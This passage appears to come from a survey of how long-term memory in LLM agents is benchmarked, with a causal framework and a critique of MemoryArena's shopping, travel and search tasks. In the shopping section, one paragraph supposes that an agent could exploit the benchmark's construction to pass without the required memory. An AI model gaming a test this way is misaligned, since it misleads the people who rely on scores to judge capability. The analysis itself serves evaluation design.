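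Zhao and colleagues also provide the best evidence that recall scores predict how well an agent acts. They connected six memory systems to the same agent and tested it on TextWorld, a text adventure, and Spider2, a set of database problems. The systems' scores on matching recall questions correlated almost perfectly with the agent's success (0.96 in TextWorld and 0.98 in Spider2). Recall scores can therefore rank memory systems well, at least when everything else stays the same.

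However, we can't infer an agent's success rate from its recall score. In Spider2, question accuracy ranged from 12.9 to 57.4 percent across the six systems, but task success ranged only from 15.6 to 26.2 percent. Six systems and one agent are also a small sample. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested memory only within an episode, where the agent knows its goal from the start. We don't know whether the correlation would be as strong if a new request came a week later with no hint of what to look up.

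### Streams of independent tasks

The other approach gives the agent a series of tasks instead of recall questions. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) uses seven existing datasets, including database queries, Python programming and medical diagnosis, and puts the items of each in random order. The agent answers an item, learns only whether it was right or wrong, and may save something before the next one arrives. The researchers state that the items in most such datasets have no time-related dependency. When they repeated some of the experiments with five different random orders, the ranking of the methods hardly changed. If the tasks depended on one another, shuffling them would make many of them unsolvable.

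Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, list "task dependency" among the features of their benchmark, but they mean that tasks share skills. If $a_m$ is the share of task $m$'s skills that task $n$ also uses, and $a_n$ the reverse, the two tasks are related to the degree

$$\frac{2\,a_m a_n}{a_m + a_n}$$

Suppose one database task uses four skills and another uses only two of those four. Then $a_m$ is 0.5, $a_n$ is 1, and the relatedness is 0.67. The agent might well learn something from the first task that helps with the second. But the software creates a new table for each database task and deletes it afterwards, so the agent's changes to the data in the first task can't affect the correct answer to the second.

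*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) builds streams of tasks from ten datasets, ranging from competition mathematics to household tasks in AlfWorld, a text-based simulator. For each new task, the agent searches its memory for similar past tasks, four by default, and uses them to produce an answer. It then stores the new experience, along with feedback on whether the answer was correct.

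Wei and colleagues write that earlier tasks in a stream provide "essential information or strategies for later ones." They may provide strategies, but as He and colleagues point out, the tasks come unchanged from benchmarks in which each one stands alone, and a competition math problem already contains all the information needed to solve it.

### Interpreting a gain or the lack of one

To see whether experience helps, a tester compares the agent's score on the stream with its score on the same tasks when it has no access to earlier ones. The results differ widely, even on the same tasks:

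| Stream | Model | Without earlier tasks | With earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamBench, medical diagnosis | GPT-4o | 70.6% | 92.0% |
| StreamBench, questions on several documents | GPT-4o | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| LifelongAgentBench, databases | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 78% |
| LifelongAgentBench, databases | Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 74% |
| Evo-Memory, BabyAI | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% | 73% |
| Evo-Memory, BabyAI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 53% |

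(The StreamBench figures are for a method that saves only correct answers, and the Evo-Memory figures are for ReMem, Wei and colleagues' own system. In LifelongAgentBench, the agents saw their 64 or 32 most recent successes, respectively, the most that each model could handle.)

A clear gain means that the agent carried something useful from earlier tasks to later ones. No recall benchmark shows this directly, and it matters to anyone who wants an agent to get better at its job. But what helped may be general. The medical stream has 1,764 patients and only 49 possible diagnoses, so an agent soon has similar cases to consult. When Wu, Tam and colleagues gave GPT-4o 16 fixed examples with correct answers and no memory of the stream, it scored 83.5 percent, so a longer prompt alone produced more than half of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the database tasks rose from 19 to 41 percent after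 it saw one earlier success, and to 73 percent with four. Format errors were among the common failures in the benchmark, so the model may have been learning the required answer format as much as anything about databases.

When memory brings no gain, the memory system may have lost the useful material or retrieved the wrong tasks, or the agent may have ignored what it was given. The earlier tasks may also have contained nothing useful. Wei and colleagues found that ReMem helped more in datasets whose tasks were more similar to one another, with correlations of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Or the model may already know enough, as Qwen2.5-32B perhaps did, since it solved 82 percent of the database tasks from the start. Harmful material can also cancel out a real benefit. In StreamBench, examples of the agent's own wrong answers lowered its scores, sometimes below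 what it achieved with no examples.

In a stream of unrelated tasks, the score alone can't show what an agent remembered, because the later tasks weren't designed to depend on the earlier ones. Suppose an agent buys a camera with a Nikon Z mount one week and is asked to find a kettle the next. It might find the kettle faster because it has learned how the shop's filters work. If it isn't faster, its notes might still contain the camera's mount, which is irrelevant to choosing a kettle.

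## What it means for one session to depend causally on another

An agent buys a television in one session and, in the next, gets the request "Buy the cheapest stand that fits my television." The shop sells a 50-inch stand for $60 and a 70-inch stand for $110. In an example from He and colleagues, a 75-inch television fits the 70-inch stand but not the 50-inch one. If the agent bought that television, it must buy the larger stand. If it bought a 50-inch television, which we can assume fits either stand, it should buy the cheaper one. The request and the shop are the same in both cases, so the correct choice depends on what the agent bought in the earlier session.

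### Dependence in the task

Let $h$ and $h'$ be two ways session $i$ could have gone, and let $x_j$ be everything in session $j$ that stays the same, such as the request and the products on sale. Write $A_j(h, x_j)$ for the set of correct actions in session $j$. Session $j$ depends causally on session $i$ if, for some $h$ and $h'$,

$$A_j(h, x_j) \neq A_j(h', x_j)$$

If the second request had been for a kettle, the same kettle would be correct whichever television the agent had bought, so the second session would not depend on the first.

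A memory test must also rule out any choice that is correct regardless of what happened in the earlier session. Suppose the user had asked for any stand that fits. Both stands would be correct for the 50-inch television, but only the larger one would be correct for the 75-inch television. The set of correct answers still depends on the television, but an agent that remembers nothing can buy the larger stand and be right either way. The word "cheapest" removes this safe choice. In their shopping tasks, He and colleagues add a preference, such as the highest rating or the lowest price, that leaves exactly one correct product.

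### Dependence in an agent's behaviour

The definition so far concerns the task and leaves out the agent. To find out whether a particular agent relies on a particular piece of information, a tester can change what is in its memory and see how often it still succeeds. For an item $X$, such as the size of the television, the effect is

$$D = P(\text{success in } j \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{keep } X \text{ in memory})) - P(\text{success in } j \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{remove } X))$$

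Both terms use the same prompt, environment and model. Suppose a tester runs the stand session 100 times with the size in memory and 100 times without it. If the agent buys the right stand 80 times with the size and 50 times without it, $D$ is 0.3, with a margin of error of about 0.13.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. It marks an intervention, which here means that the tester sets the contents of the memory instead of only recording them. Without an intervention, the comparison can mislead. For example, clear product descriptions may make it easier for an agent to buy both the right television and the right stand. Success in the two purchases would then be correlated even if the agent carried nothing from one session to the next.

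The same problem arises when a tester searches old logs for runs in which the agent retrieved a certain memory. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, define the usefulness of a memory as a difference between two interventions, much like $D$. They explain that the user's request distorts simple comparisons, since it affects both what the system retrieves and how hard the task is. Here is an invented log in which retrieving the size makes no difference at all:

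| Request | Runs with the size retrieved | Runs without it | Success rate in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly worded | 80 | 20 | 90% |
| Vague | 20 | 80 | 30% |

The agent succeeded in 78 percent of the runs where it retrieved the size and in 42 percent of the others. The entire 36-point gap comes from the wording of the requests.

### What it takes to remove a memory

A tester also has to decide what "remove" means. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) compares a run in which the model has only one memory with a run in which it has none. Behnam and Wang instead compare the full store with the same store minus one memory. These comparisons can give different results. If two notes both record the size of the television, each looks useful on its own, but deleting either one from the full store changes nothing because the other remains.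 For $D$ to measure reliance on the information, the tester has to remove every copy and anything else that reveals the size, such as the model number.

This is easy when the size has its own line in a text file and harder when a summary mixes it with other information. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares memory in brains and language models and reports that nobody can yet delete one complete memory from either without changing related knowledge.

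Removing a note also shortens the prompt, and that change alone can affect the model. When Behnam and Wang define the effect of retrieving a memory, they account for this by filling the empty slot with the next-best memory. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same prompt template for their no-memory runs but leave the block for retrieved text empty.

### When the effect is zero

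The effect also depends on how often the read step finds the item. Let $r$ be the probability of retrieving $X$, $a$ the success rate when the agent has it, and $b$ the success rate when it doesn't. With $X$ in the store, the agent succeeds at the rate $ra + (1-r)b$, and without it at the rate $b$, so

$$D = r\,(a - b)$$

If the agent retrieves the size half the time and succeeds at rates of 0.9 with it and 0.5 without it, $D$ is 0.2. If it never retrieves the size, $D$ is 0, although the size would have been just as useful. In Behnam and Wang's experiments, retrieval failures of this kind affected 54 percent of the memories needed in LongMemEval and 67 percent of those needed in LoCoMo. The evidence that the product Mem0 failed to retrieve had a median rank of 139 among 291 stored memories.

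Their remedy is to reserve a few places in the context for memories drawn at random with known probabilities, so that every candidate has a chance of being included and its effect can be measured. This improved the separation between needed and unneeded memories from 0.54 to 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A measure of how well a whole memory system works should include failures to retrieve, and $D$ does. But $D$ leaves out failures to write, because the tester makes sure that $X$ is in the store. To include them, the tester has to let the system write its own notes and compare its results with its results when the store is empty.

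### Order, similarity and helpfulness

Sessions can come in a fixed order without one depending on another. He and colleagues had annotators discard groups of search questions if answering one question required information from a later one. This check shows that an agent can answer the questions in the given order, but not that it needs the earlier answers, since a question that stands alone would also pass.

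An old memory may also resemble the new request but be useless, like the rejected lens kit that a search for "lens" might return. Srivastava warns that related memories can be out of date or misleading, and acting on one can make $D$ negative. *Harness the Memory* compares 11 memory methods with the rest of the set-up fixed. Retrieving more entries helped with questions about long conversations but hurt agents on the household tasks in AlfWorld. In the one model that the researchers examined for a cause, attention had shifted from the current task to the retrieved text.

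A positive $D$ shows that an item helped, but the agent may not have needed it. A note about where the shop keeps its size filter might raise the success rate from 70 to 80 percent, even though the agent can usually find the filter by itself. The agent does need to remember the size of the television, because if both televisions are equally likely and nothing else reveals which one it bought, no agent can beat 50 percent without that memory.

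### The routes into a later session

He and colleagues describe work over several sessions as a loop of reading, acting and writing. Let $c_{i,t}$ be the instruction for session $i$ together with everything the agent has seen and done in that session before step $t$, and let $c_i$ be the complete record of the session. With the other symbols as before, the loop is

$$m_{i,t} = \text{Retrieve}(M_i,\; c_{i,t})$$
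$$a_{i,t} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_{i,t},\; m_{i,t})$$
$$M_{i+1} = \text{Update}(M_i,\; c_i)$$

The store $M_1$ is empty. After session 1, the system writes the purchase of the television into $M_2$, and in session 2 it can read that record and use it to choose a stand. In their experiments, He and colleagues let the system read from memory only once per session, at the start, to save money. An agent that discovers halfway through the session that stands come in different sizes therefore can't look up the size of the television.

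The second equation also shows how else the size could reach the agent. It could be in $c_{i,t}$, either in the instruction or in the pages the agent opens. The model behind $\pi$ might also know it from training or work it out. The agent's own actions during the session add no information, because it chose them using these same sources. If none of the sources contains the size, the agent can still guess it correctly by chance.

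### Three conditions for a valid test

A later session tests memory of an earlier one if:

1. The agent needs the information, because different versions of the earlier session call for different actions and no single action is right in all of them.
2. No other route supplies it.
3. The agent can solve the task once it has the information.

If the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time with the size in the prompt, 50 percent when it has to guess, and 60 percent using its own memory, then memory provided 10 of the 45 percentage points available. If the agent can't work the shop's checkout, it will fail every time, even with the size in the prompt. Its score with memory will also be zero, so we can't use that score to tell what it remembers. If the agent can get the size another way, it will score 95 percent with or without memory.

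The cases below all look like tests of memory, and most of them fail on the second condition.

In He and colleagues' web search tasks, each session adds a condition to a search, and only the answer in the final session determines whether the agent has solved the task. The final session's prompt contains the full original question, so the agent doesn't have to remember the conditions, though it may still benefit from what it found earlier.

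**The agent left a file or a record.** If the shop has a page of past orders, as WebArena's does, the agent can read the size of the television there. The correct stand still depends on the earlier purchase, but $D$ may be zero because the agent no longer needs its memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study such traces mathematically in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier, as a folded page corner does for a reader who always marks their place. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from it without losing information about what comes next.

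They also had simple programs learn to reach a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. A program that could see the shortest path earned more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than one that couldn't see it earned with 64. Martin and colleagues measure how much the environment contributes by comparing it with a copy in which observations no longer guarantee anything about the past. In the shop, the equivalent would be hiding the order page.

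**The agent can look the fact up again.** Some facts can be checked in a reliable source outside the earlier session. For example, a booking system may hold a customer's membership status. Merin and colleagues found that agents often relied on earlier sessions and skipped the tool calls that would have checked the customer's current situation. The calls for membership status and benefits had the highest failure rates. A test that rewarded the agent for remembering the status would penalize it for checking, which is the better habit, especially if the status can change. Memory may still save time here, but to measure that, a tester would have to count steps as well as successes.

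**The agent can guess the answer.** In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) use a maze in which the agent sees at the start which of two goals gives the reward, walks down a long corridor and then has to choose. The best agent without memory gets half the full reward on average.

An agent can also do better than random guessing without remembering anything. In He and colleagues' shopping tasks, each later purchase offers five products, three of which are compatible with the earlier purchases. The correct one is the best of these three by price or rating. An agent that has forgotten everything can pick the best of all five. If compatibility is unrelated to price or rating, that product would be compatible, and therefore correct, 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick.

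He and colleagues took their mathematics problems from published papers and ordered each paper's intermediate results, or lemmas, so that later questions build on earlier ones. A model trained on one of these papers may reproduce a lemma even if it has no memory of the session in which it proved it. Emptying the memory store doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Testers can avoid this problem by using invented facts, such as the random codes that Busch and colleagues planted in their long sessions.

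### How a stronger model can dissolve a dependence

A model that has never seen the paper might still prove the lemma again when a later question requires it. For that model, answering the later question doesn't depend on remembering the earlier one, but a weaker model may be unable to answer it without the stored result.

The same is true of searches. He and colleagues started with the 830 questions in an existing benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, and removed those that a model with search tools could answer in a single interaction, since these don't require long-term memory. After this and further checks, 221 remained. But which questions the filter removes depends on the agent used. A better agent might answer more of the remaining questions in a single interaction, which would raise its score without any improvement in memory. For tasks like these, testers have to repeat the run without memory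 for every new model.

The television is different, because no amount of skill reveals which one the user owns if nothing in the later session shows it. For an agent without memory, the highest achievable success rate is

$$g = \max_a P(a \in A_j \mid x_j)$$

Here $g$ is the probability that the best single guess is correct, given everything the agent can see. With two equally likely televisions and no clues, $g$ is 0.5 for every model. But the lemma follows from the definitions in the prompt, so $g$ is 1 for a model that is good enough at mathematics. Dependence on a user's choice or a random draw therefore remains as models improve, provided that they have no other way to learn the result. Dependence on something that can be derived again holds only for agents that can't derive it in the time they have.

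### Whether saved notes are memory or environment

Many agents keep their notes in ordinary files, which could count as part of the agent's memory or part of its environment. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error, have treated memory both ways. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, the agent consists of some memory bits and a learner that has no memory of its own. The learner sees both the bits and the outside world, and its actions can change both. With enough bits, the best policy for the learner makes the agent as a whole behave optimally.

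Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The act of remembering*, describe nearly the same arrangement but make the store part of the environment, which they call a memory-augmented environment. In one of their examples, an agent has to switch off a force that pulls it downwards before fetching a cookie. The agent can't see whether the force is on, but a single bit is enough to record it. Two standard learning methods still failed to use that bit reliably, so a large enough store doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it well.

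Both descriptions are mathematically valid, so the tester has to choose one and use it consistently. A sensible rule is to count notes as memory if their purpose is to carry information forward and the tester can delete them without changing the task. Edited code in a project folder and the order in the shop's records belong to the environment because they are part of the work. A file of instructions the user wrote is closer to a prompt.

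This choice affects $D$. Suppose a coding agent saves its notes in the project folder, and the tester switches off the agent's built-in memory but leaves the folder alone. The agent can still read its notes in the supposed no-memory run, so $D$ comes out too low. If the tester instead restores the folder to its original state between sessions, the agent loses both its notes and the earlier changes to the code, so the later task may no longer be the same.

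### What one session passes on to the next

The size of the television is a fact. A session can also pass on a constraint, such as the user's remark that the stand must not have glass shelves, or an intermediate result, such as a lemma or the total spent so far. In one of He and colleagues' shopping tasks, each prompt gives the $220 budget for all six purchases. The agent has spent $120.48 by the fifth purchase, and it needs that figure from earlier sessions to know how much it has left. A session can also pass on a procedure, such as how to use the shop's filters. Procedures are usually helpful rather than necessary, because an agent can often work them out again.

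Intermediate results raise an extra problem because the agent produces them and may get them wrong. One of He and colleagues' example searches is for a woman who took her first degree and her later degrees at different universities, got to name a location and co-wrote a paper between 2020 and 2023. In the first session, the agent had only the condition about degrees and answered "Barack Obama". It kept this name through the later sessions and gave it as the final answer with 95 percent confidence. The agent failed because its memory accurately preserved a wrong answer. So when $X$ is an intermediate result, the tester has to specify whether the memory contains the agent's own answer or the correct one.

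Psychologists' categories of memory divide the material differently. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents working over long periods need episodic memory, the kind that people have of particular events. They give it five properties:

- It lasts.
- The agent can reason about it explicitly.
- It forms after a single exposure.
- It concerns one particular event.
- It includes context, such as when and why something happened.

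General knowledge, or semantic memory, has only the first two of these properties, and procedural memory has only the first. Working memory doesn't last, but it has all the other properties.

The request for a stand tests much of this list, because the agent bought the television once and has to use its memory of that purchase a week later. It doesn't test memory for context, since the agent can succeed without knowing when or why the user wanted the television. A request for "the stand I liked before my brother talked me out of it" would test that. Pink and colleagues observe that systems storing memories outside the model often lack this kind of detail.

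*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) separates declarative from procedural memory by the number of environments and episodes involved, instead of using the psychological distinction. Memory is declarative if the agent uses knowledge within one environment and one episode, and procedural if it transfers skills across several environments or episodes. This works well for mazes but less well for sessions. If every session is an episode, remembering the size of a television from an earlier session counts as procedural, even though the size is a fact. The same memory counts as declarative if the whole series of purchases is one episode, as in He and colleagues' set-up.

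### Memory in place of a hidden state

He and colleagues also describe their benchmark as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The true situation is called the state, and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. In the stand session, the state includes the television in the user's living room, and the observations are the request and the shop's pages. The agent can at best form a belief, which gives each possible state a probability based on everything the agent has seen so far.

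In this model, memory has to preserve whatever the belief depends on. If $z$ is the hidden state and $H$ the full history of earlier sessions, the retrieved material $m$ is sufficient when

$$P(z \mid m,\; x_j) = P(z \mid H,\; x_j)$$

The agent then knows as much about the state as it would with the whole history. In practice, it needs only the parts of the state that affect the current task, so whether a note is sufficient depends on which tasks come later. The note "75-inch television" is enough for choosing a stand, but not for choosing a cable, because the agent then has to know which sockets the television has.

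He et al. use the same model to interpret the fall in scores over successive sessions. They attribute it to what they call belief drift, in which small errors in the agent's belief build up until they dominate its decisions. But the model fits the television example better than the lemma example. The television is hidden from an agent that has forgotten it, whereas a lemma that follows from the prompt is only difficult to find, and probabilities over hidden states don't capture that difficulty.

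### How far back a task reaches

Ni and colleagues provide exact definitions of how much history a task involves. The reward memory length, $m_{\text{reward}}$, is the smallest number $n$ for which the last $n$ observations and the actions between them predict the current reward as well as the full history does. With $H_t$ for the full history up to step $t$ and $H_t^{(n)}$ for this recent part of it, the condition is

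$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid H_t^{(n)},\, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid H_t,\, a_t]$$

for every possible history $H_t$ and action $a_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward.

The transition memory length, $m_{\text{transit}}$, is the corresponding number for predicting the next observation. The policy memory length, $l_{\text{mem}}$, is how far back the agent's own choices depend on the history. For an optimal policy $\pi^*$ that uses as little memory as possible, Ni and colleagues prove that

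$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}},\, m_{\text{transit}})$$

The reward memory length is close to the task-level definition of dependence, since both describe how the past affects what counts as success. The policy memory length describes what an ideal agent has to remember, and it can be much shorter. In the Repeat First task, the agent earns a reward whenever its action matches the first thing it saw. The reward at step 831 still depends on step 1, but an agent that has been right so far only has to repeat its last action, so it needs a memory of two steps.

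The same can happen across sessions. If a user chose a brand of coffee in January and has reordered it every week since, an agent in December needs only last week's order, so reporting a dependency distance of eleven months would overstate it.

These lengths don't measure how much the agent has to remember. The size of a television and a travel plan with 30 entries can have the same memory length. The lengths also don't measure how hard it is to learn which early actions lead to rewards later, which Ni and colleagues treat separately as credit assignment. They moved the clue in their maze one step away from the start, so the agent had to go and look at it before setting off. Agents based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, had handled memory lengths of up to 1,500 steps in the original maze but failed at 250 in the new version. An agent that has to decide whether to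 save a note for a later session faces a similar problem, because the note helps only after the current session ends.

Cherepanov and colleagues compare the distance between an event and its use with the amount of history that the agent can process at once. If an event starts at step $t_e$ and lasts for $\Delta t$ further steps, and the agent has to recall it at step $t_r$, the correlation horizon is

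$$\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1$$

An agent with a context of $K$ steps needs long-term memory for the task when the horizon $\xi$ is greater than $K$, and only short-term memory otherwise. The same task can therefore test long-term memory in one agent and short-term memory in another. Testing on a mix of horizons can also hide a weakness in long-term memory. Cherepanov and colleagues trained an agent with a context of 14 steps to recall an object at the end of a corridor. The agent did well when the horizon varied between 7 and 22 steps, because many of the corridors were short enough to fit in its context, but it failed when the horizon was fixed at 22.

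In a new session, the agent can't access a purchase from an earlier session until the memory system brings it back, whether the purchase was ten steps ago or ten thousand. If the system pastes in the entire history, and the history fits, the television is back in the agent's context. By Cherepanov and colleagues' definition, choosing the stand then requires only short-term memory, while an agent that has to look up the television's size in a searchable memory store needs long-term memory for the same purchase.

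## How MemoryArena makes later sessions depend on earlier ones

He et al. built MemoryArena from work that people often spread over several sittings: buying products that have to fit together, planning a trip for a growing group, narrowing down a search, and working through a long derivation. Each task is a series of subtasks, with one session per subtask. The series tests memory only if the agent needs information from earlier sessions, has no other way to get it, and can solve the subtask with it. How well the tasks meet these three conditions varies a lot by domain.

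| Domain | Tasks | Sessions per task | Sessions in total | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled shopping | 150 | 6 | 900 | 99 |
| Group travel | 270 | 5–8 | 1,869 | 237 |
| Progressive web search | 221 | 2–16 | 1,641 | 82 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 2–16 | 354 | 25 |
| Physics | 20 | 2–12 | 86 | 14 |

The step counts come from *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026), which ran its own agents on the benchmark, and other agents may take more or fewer steps. The MemoryArena paper gives 256 web search tasks, but Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* that the released data contain 221. They work for a company that sells a memory system, a conflict of interest they disclose. With 221 search tasks, the sessions total 4,850, which matches the number of subtasks that He and colleagues report.

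### How a task runs

Each task starts with an empty memory store, so nothing carries over from one task to the next. Before each subtask, the system reads from the store, and the software inserts the retrieved material into the prompt in a marked block. After the subtask, the system updates the store.

After a search session, the memory system receives the question, the agent's answer and the full record of its searches. In Zhan and colleagues' runs with the memory product Mem0, the median record was 58,217 tokens long and the longest was 216,751. Mem0's online service rejects any single write of more than 100,000 tokens, so the researchers had to truncate records for that system.

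Because the agent creates these records itself, MemoryArena tests the write step on the agent's own work, which is unusual. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang and colleagues note that no benchmark in their main comparison makes later sessions depend on memories the agent wrote in earlier ones. Those benchmarks took their histories from finished dialogues or other runs, so the study used MemoryArena as a supplement.

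Other researchers have changed the protocol, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. *Beyond Semantic Organization* reads from memory before every action instead of once per session. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) runs 40 of the shopping tasks in its own software and returns at most three records at a time. *GAAMA* (2026) stores the correct answer after each step, regardless of what the tested system answered.

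One of the paper's reviewers asked for a version that runs the whole task as a single long session, to see how much of the difficulty comes from the breaks between sessions. He et al. replied that this would not isolate the effect of the breaks, because models also get worse as their context grows. That is a fair objection to using the single-session version as the only comparison, but the published benchmark can't separate the two effects either.

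### Shopping: the soundbar and the wall mount

The shopping tasks use products from the five largest departments in WebShop (electronics, home decor, baking, beauty and grocery). MemoryArena uses handwritten rules for which product features go together, with the features extracted from product descriptions. A search through more than a million products found tens of thousands of chains of products that obey the rules. Annotators inspected the chains and removed invalid combinations, which left 150 tasks, 30 per department, with six purchases each.

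In one of the published cases, the agent buys an LED television in session 1 and a compact Sony soundbar, a speaker that sits below the screen, in session 2. In session 3, it has to buy a wall mount. The prompt for session 3 includes these rules:

- "Dolby Atmos" soundbars go with "Low Profile" mounts.
- "Compact" soundbars go with "Articulating" mounts, which have a movable arm.
- "Compact" soundbars rule out "Low Profile" mounts.

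The agent therefore has the rules but needs its memory to know which one applies. An agent with its full history in context saw that the soundbar was compact and bought an articulating mount. A second agent searched its memory by keyword and retrieved some product options and compatibility notes, but not the record of the purchase. It bought a low-profile mount because that fitted the television.

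This example meets the first condition because the low-profile mount would have been right if the agent had bought a Dolby Atmos soundbar. Common sense is not much help in choosing the mount, since there is no obvious physical reason why a small soundbar would rule out a flat one. The MemoryArena paper also doesn't describe a page of past orders that the agent could consult.

After an agent's first mistake, however, a later wrong answer is no longer good evidence of forgetting, because the answer key depends on what the agent should have bought earlier. The benchmark's project page, *MemoryArena*, shows one target product for each purchase, and the scoring program checks for exactly that product. Suppose an agent mistakenly buys a Dolby Atmos soundbar in session 2 and remembers this accurately in session 3. It will then choose a low-profile mount, which matches what it owns, and get no credit.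 An agent that has forgotten the soundbar might pick the articulating mount by luck and score the point. GAAMA avoids this problem by storing the correct answer.

### How far an agent can get by ignoring compatibility

From the second purchase on, each list of five products contains three compatible products and two incompatible ones. MemoryArena randomly selects a stated preference for the highest rating, the highest price or the lowest price, and the target is the compatible product that best meets it.

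An agent that remembers nothing can still pick the best of all five, which is the target three times in five if compatibility has nothing to do with price or rating. For one purchase and for all five dependent purchases, its chances are

$$P(\text{one purchase}) = \frac{3}{5}, \qquad P(\text{all five}) = \left(\frac{3}{5}\right)^5 \approx 0.078$$

The first purchase depends only on the preference, so this agent gets it right as well. Without any memory, it would complete about 8 percent of the tasks, or 12 of the 150. On average it would make four of the six purchases correctly, for a progress score of 0.67. An agent that picked at random would get all five dependent purchases right 0.03 percent of the time.

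The true figure could be higher or lower. For example, if large television stands cost more than small ones, an agent told to buy the cheapest will pick one that is too small more than 40% of the time. Testers can look up the price and rating of all five products in every session and count how often the best one is the target, instead of relying on the assumption. A memory system should be judged against that number rather than against zero.

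The list of options may also reveal what the agent bought earlier. In another published task, the agent buys a facial cleanser and then a toner. The rules allow only an "Astringent" toner with a gel cleanser and forbid "Milky" and "Rose" ones. If the agent bought a gel cleanser, the three compatible toners must therefore be astringents, and the two incompatible ones must be milky or rose. An agent that has forgotten the cleanser could still choose correctly every time by noticing that three of the five toners share a feature and buying the best of those three. This works wherever the rules allow a single match, and an agent that knows how the benchmark was built would have reason to try it. None of the published cases shows an agent doing this, but testers could prevent it by varying the number of compatible products.

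Shopping also requires skills other than memory. The agent has to open the product pages to compare them, because the prompt doesn't include prices or ratings. GAAMA leaves out the shopping tasks for this reason. Better memory would not have prevented one mistake, in which GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturizer it found, for $19.99, while two other models compared the options and found the right one for $13.45.

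### Travel: joining someone else's dinner

The travel tasks start from 45 one-person trips in an older benchmark, TravelPlanner. Each trip comes with a finished plan listing the flights, meals, sights and hotels for every day. MemoryArena turns these into 270 group trips by adding five to eight travellers one at a time. Each new traveller follows the first person's plan by default but asks for some changes, and the agent has to produce a complete plan for that traveller.

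Two kinds of request refer to other travellers. In a "join" request, a traveller asks to share an activity, as when Emma wants to stay at the same hotel as Eric on the first night. In a "relation" request, a traveller describes what they want by comparison. Jasmine wants breakfast on day 2 at a place that costs within 10 percent of Rebecca's lunch on day 3 and has a higher rating. Rebecca's lunch cost $48 at a restaurant rated 2.9, so the breakfast has to cost between $43.20 and $52.80. One agent correctly found a restaurant at $45 with a rating of 3.2. Requests can build on one another in chains of up to four steps, and He and colleagues designed each request to have only one valid answer in the database.

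A join request is the cleanest memory test in MemoryArena. Emma's prompt doesn't name Eric's hotel, the agent can't work it out by planning well, and it is unlikely to guess correctly because a city has many hotels. The exception is when Eric kept the first traveller's hotel, since an agent could then get the right answer by copying the original plan.

Many of the other requests need no memory of earlier sessions. Eric asks for a breakfast place that serves desserts and bakery food for about $67.60 to $80.40, which the agent can find by searching the database. *GAAMA* kept only the items for which memory alone determines the answer, and found 1,550 of them in 960 of the 1,599 sessions that follow the first in each task. The other 639 sessions (40 percent) contain no such item, although some may have relation requests, which require both memory and a search. A score averaged over all requests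 therefore reflects ordinary database work as well as memory.

How much the travel tasks rely on memory also depends on how the agent gets the first traveller's plan. According to the paper, this plan goes into memory at the start, whereas memory otherwise begins empty. One agent failed to retrieve the first traveller's details and looked for flights from New York on the wrong date, when the group was leaving from St. Petersburg. That agent clearly had no other source for the details. But the project page describes the plan as background information for all the subtasks. If a tester's software repeats this background in every prompt, the agent needs memory only for what the later travellers chose.

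The third condition is the weak point. To pass a session, an agent has to satisfy all of its roughly eight linked constraints. Suppose an agent has perfect memory and meets each constraint 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would pass a session 43 percent of the time ($0.9^8$) and complete a group of seven added travellers in about 0.3 percent of cases. No published agent has completed a whole group, and by this arithmetic even one with an excellent memory would rarely do so. For the same reason, He and colleagues added a softer score that counts the share of constraints met.

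### Web search: one question in pieces

The search questions come from BrowseComp-Plus and concern obscure facts. In the original BrowseComp, agents search the live web, so results change from day to day. *CAFE* (2026) explains that BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents and a shared search tool, so every agent searches the same material. This makes the test repeatable. It also means that an agent that has forgotten what it found in session 1 can look it up again in session 8.

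MemoryArena filtered out the questions that an agent could answer in a single interaction. The remaining questions are the ones this agent got wrong. It may have missed some because the search was hard, so its wrong answers don't prove that memory would have helped.

A model then split each remaining question into subquestions. He and colleagues write that having annotators check the subquestions' order enforces "a strict causal ordering among subqueries." However, in the prompt for splitting the questions, printed in an appendix, they tell the model that subquestions "MUST be completely self-contained and answerable independently" and forbid phrases such as "this person".

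The published examples include subquestions that depend on an earlier answer and subquestions that don't. In one task, the second subquestion asks for the founding members of "the band identified in the previous subquery", which an agent can't answer without knowing which band it found. In another, the first subquestion asks for the name of a Ghanaian doctor who sailed to Scotland on a ship called the Copacabana to study medicine. The second asks for the date of death of the Ghanaian doctor profiled in a book by an organization formed in 1952, so an agent can work on it without having seen the first. Nobody has published a count of the two kinds, so the share of the 1,420 subquestions that depend on an earlier answer is unknown.

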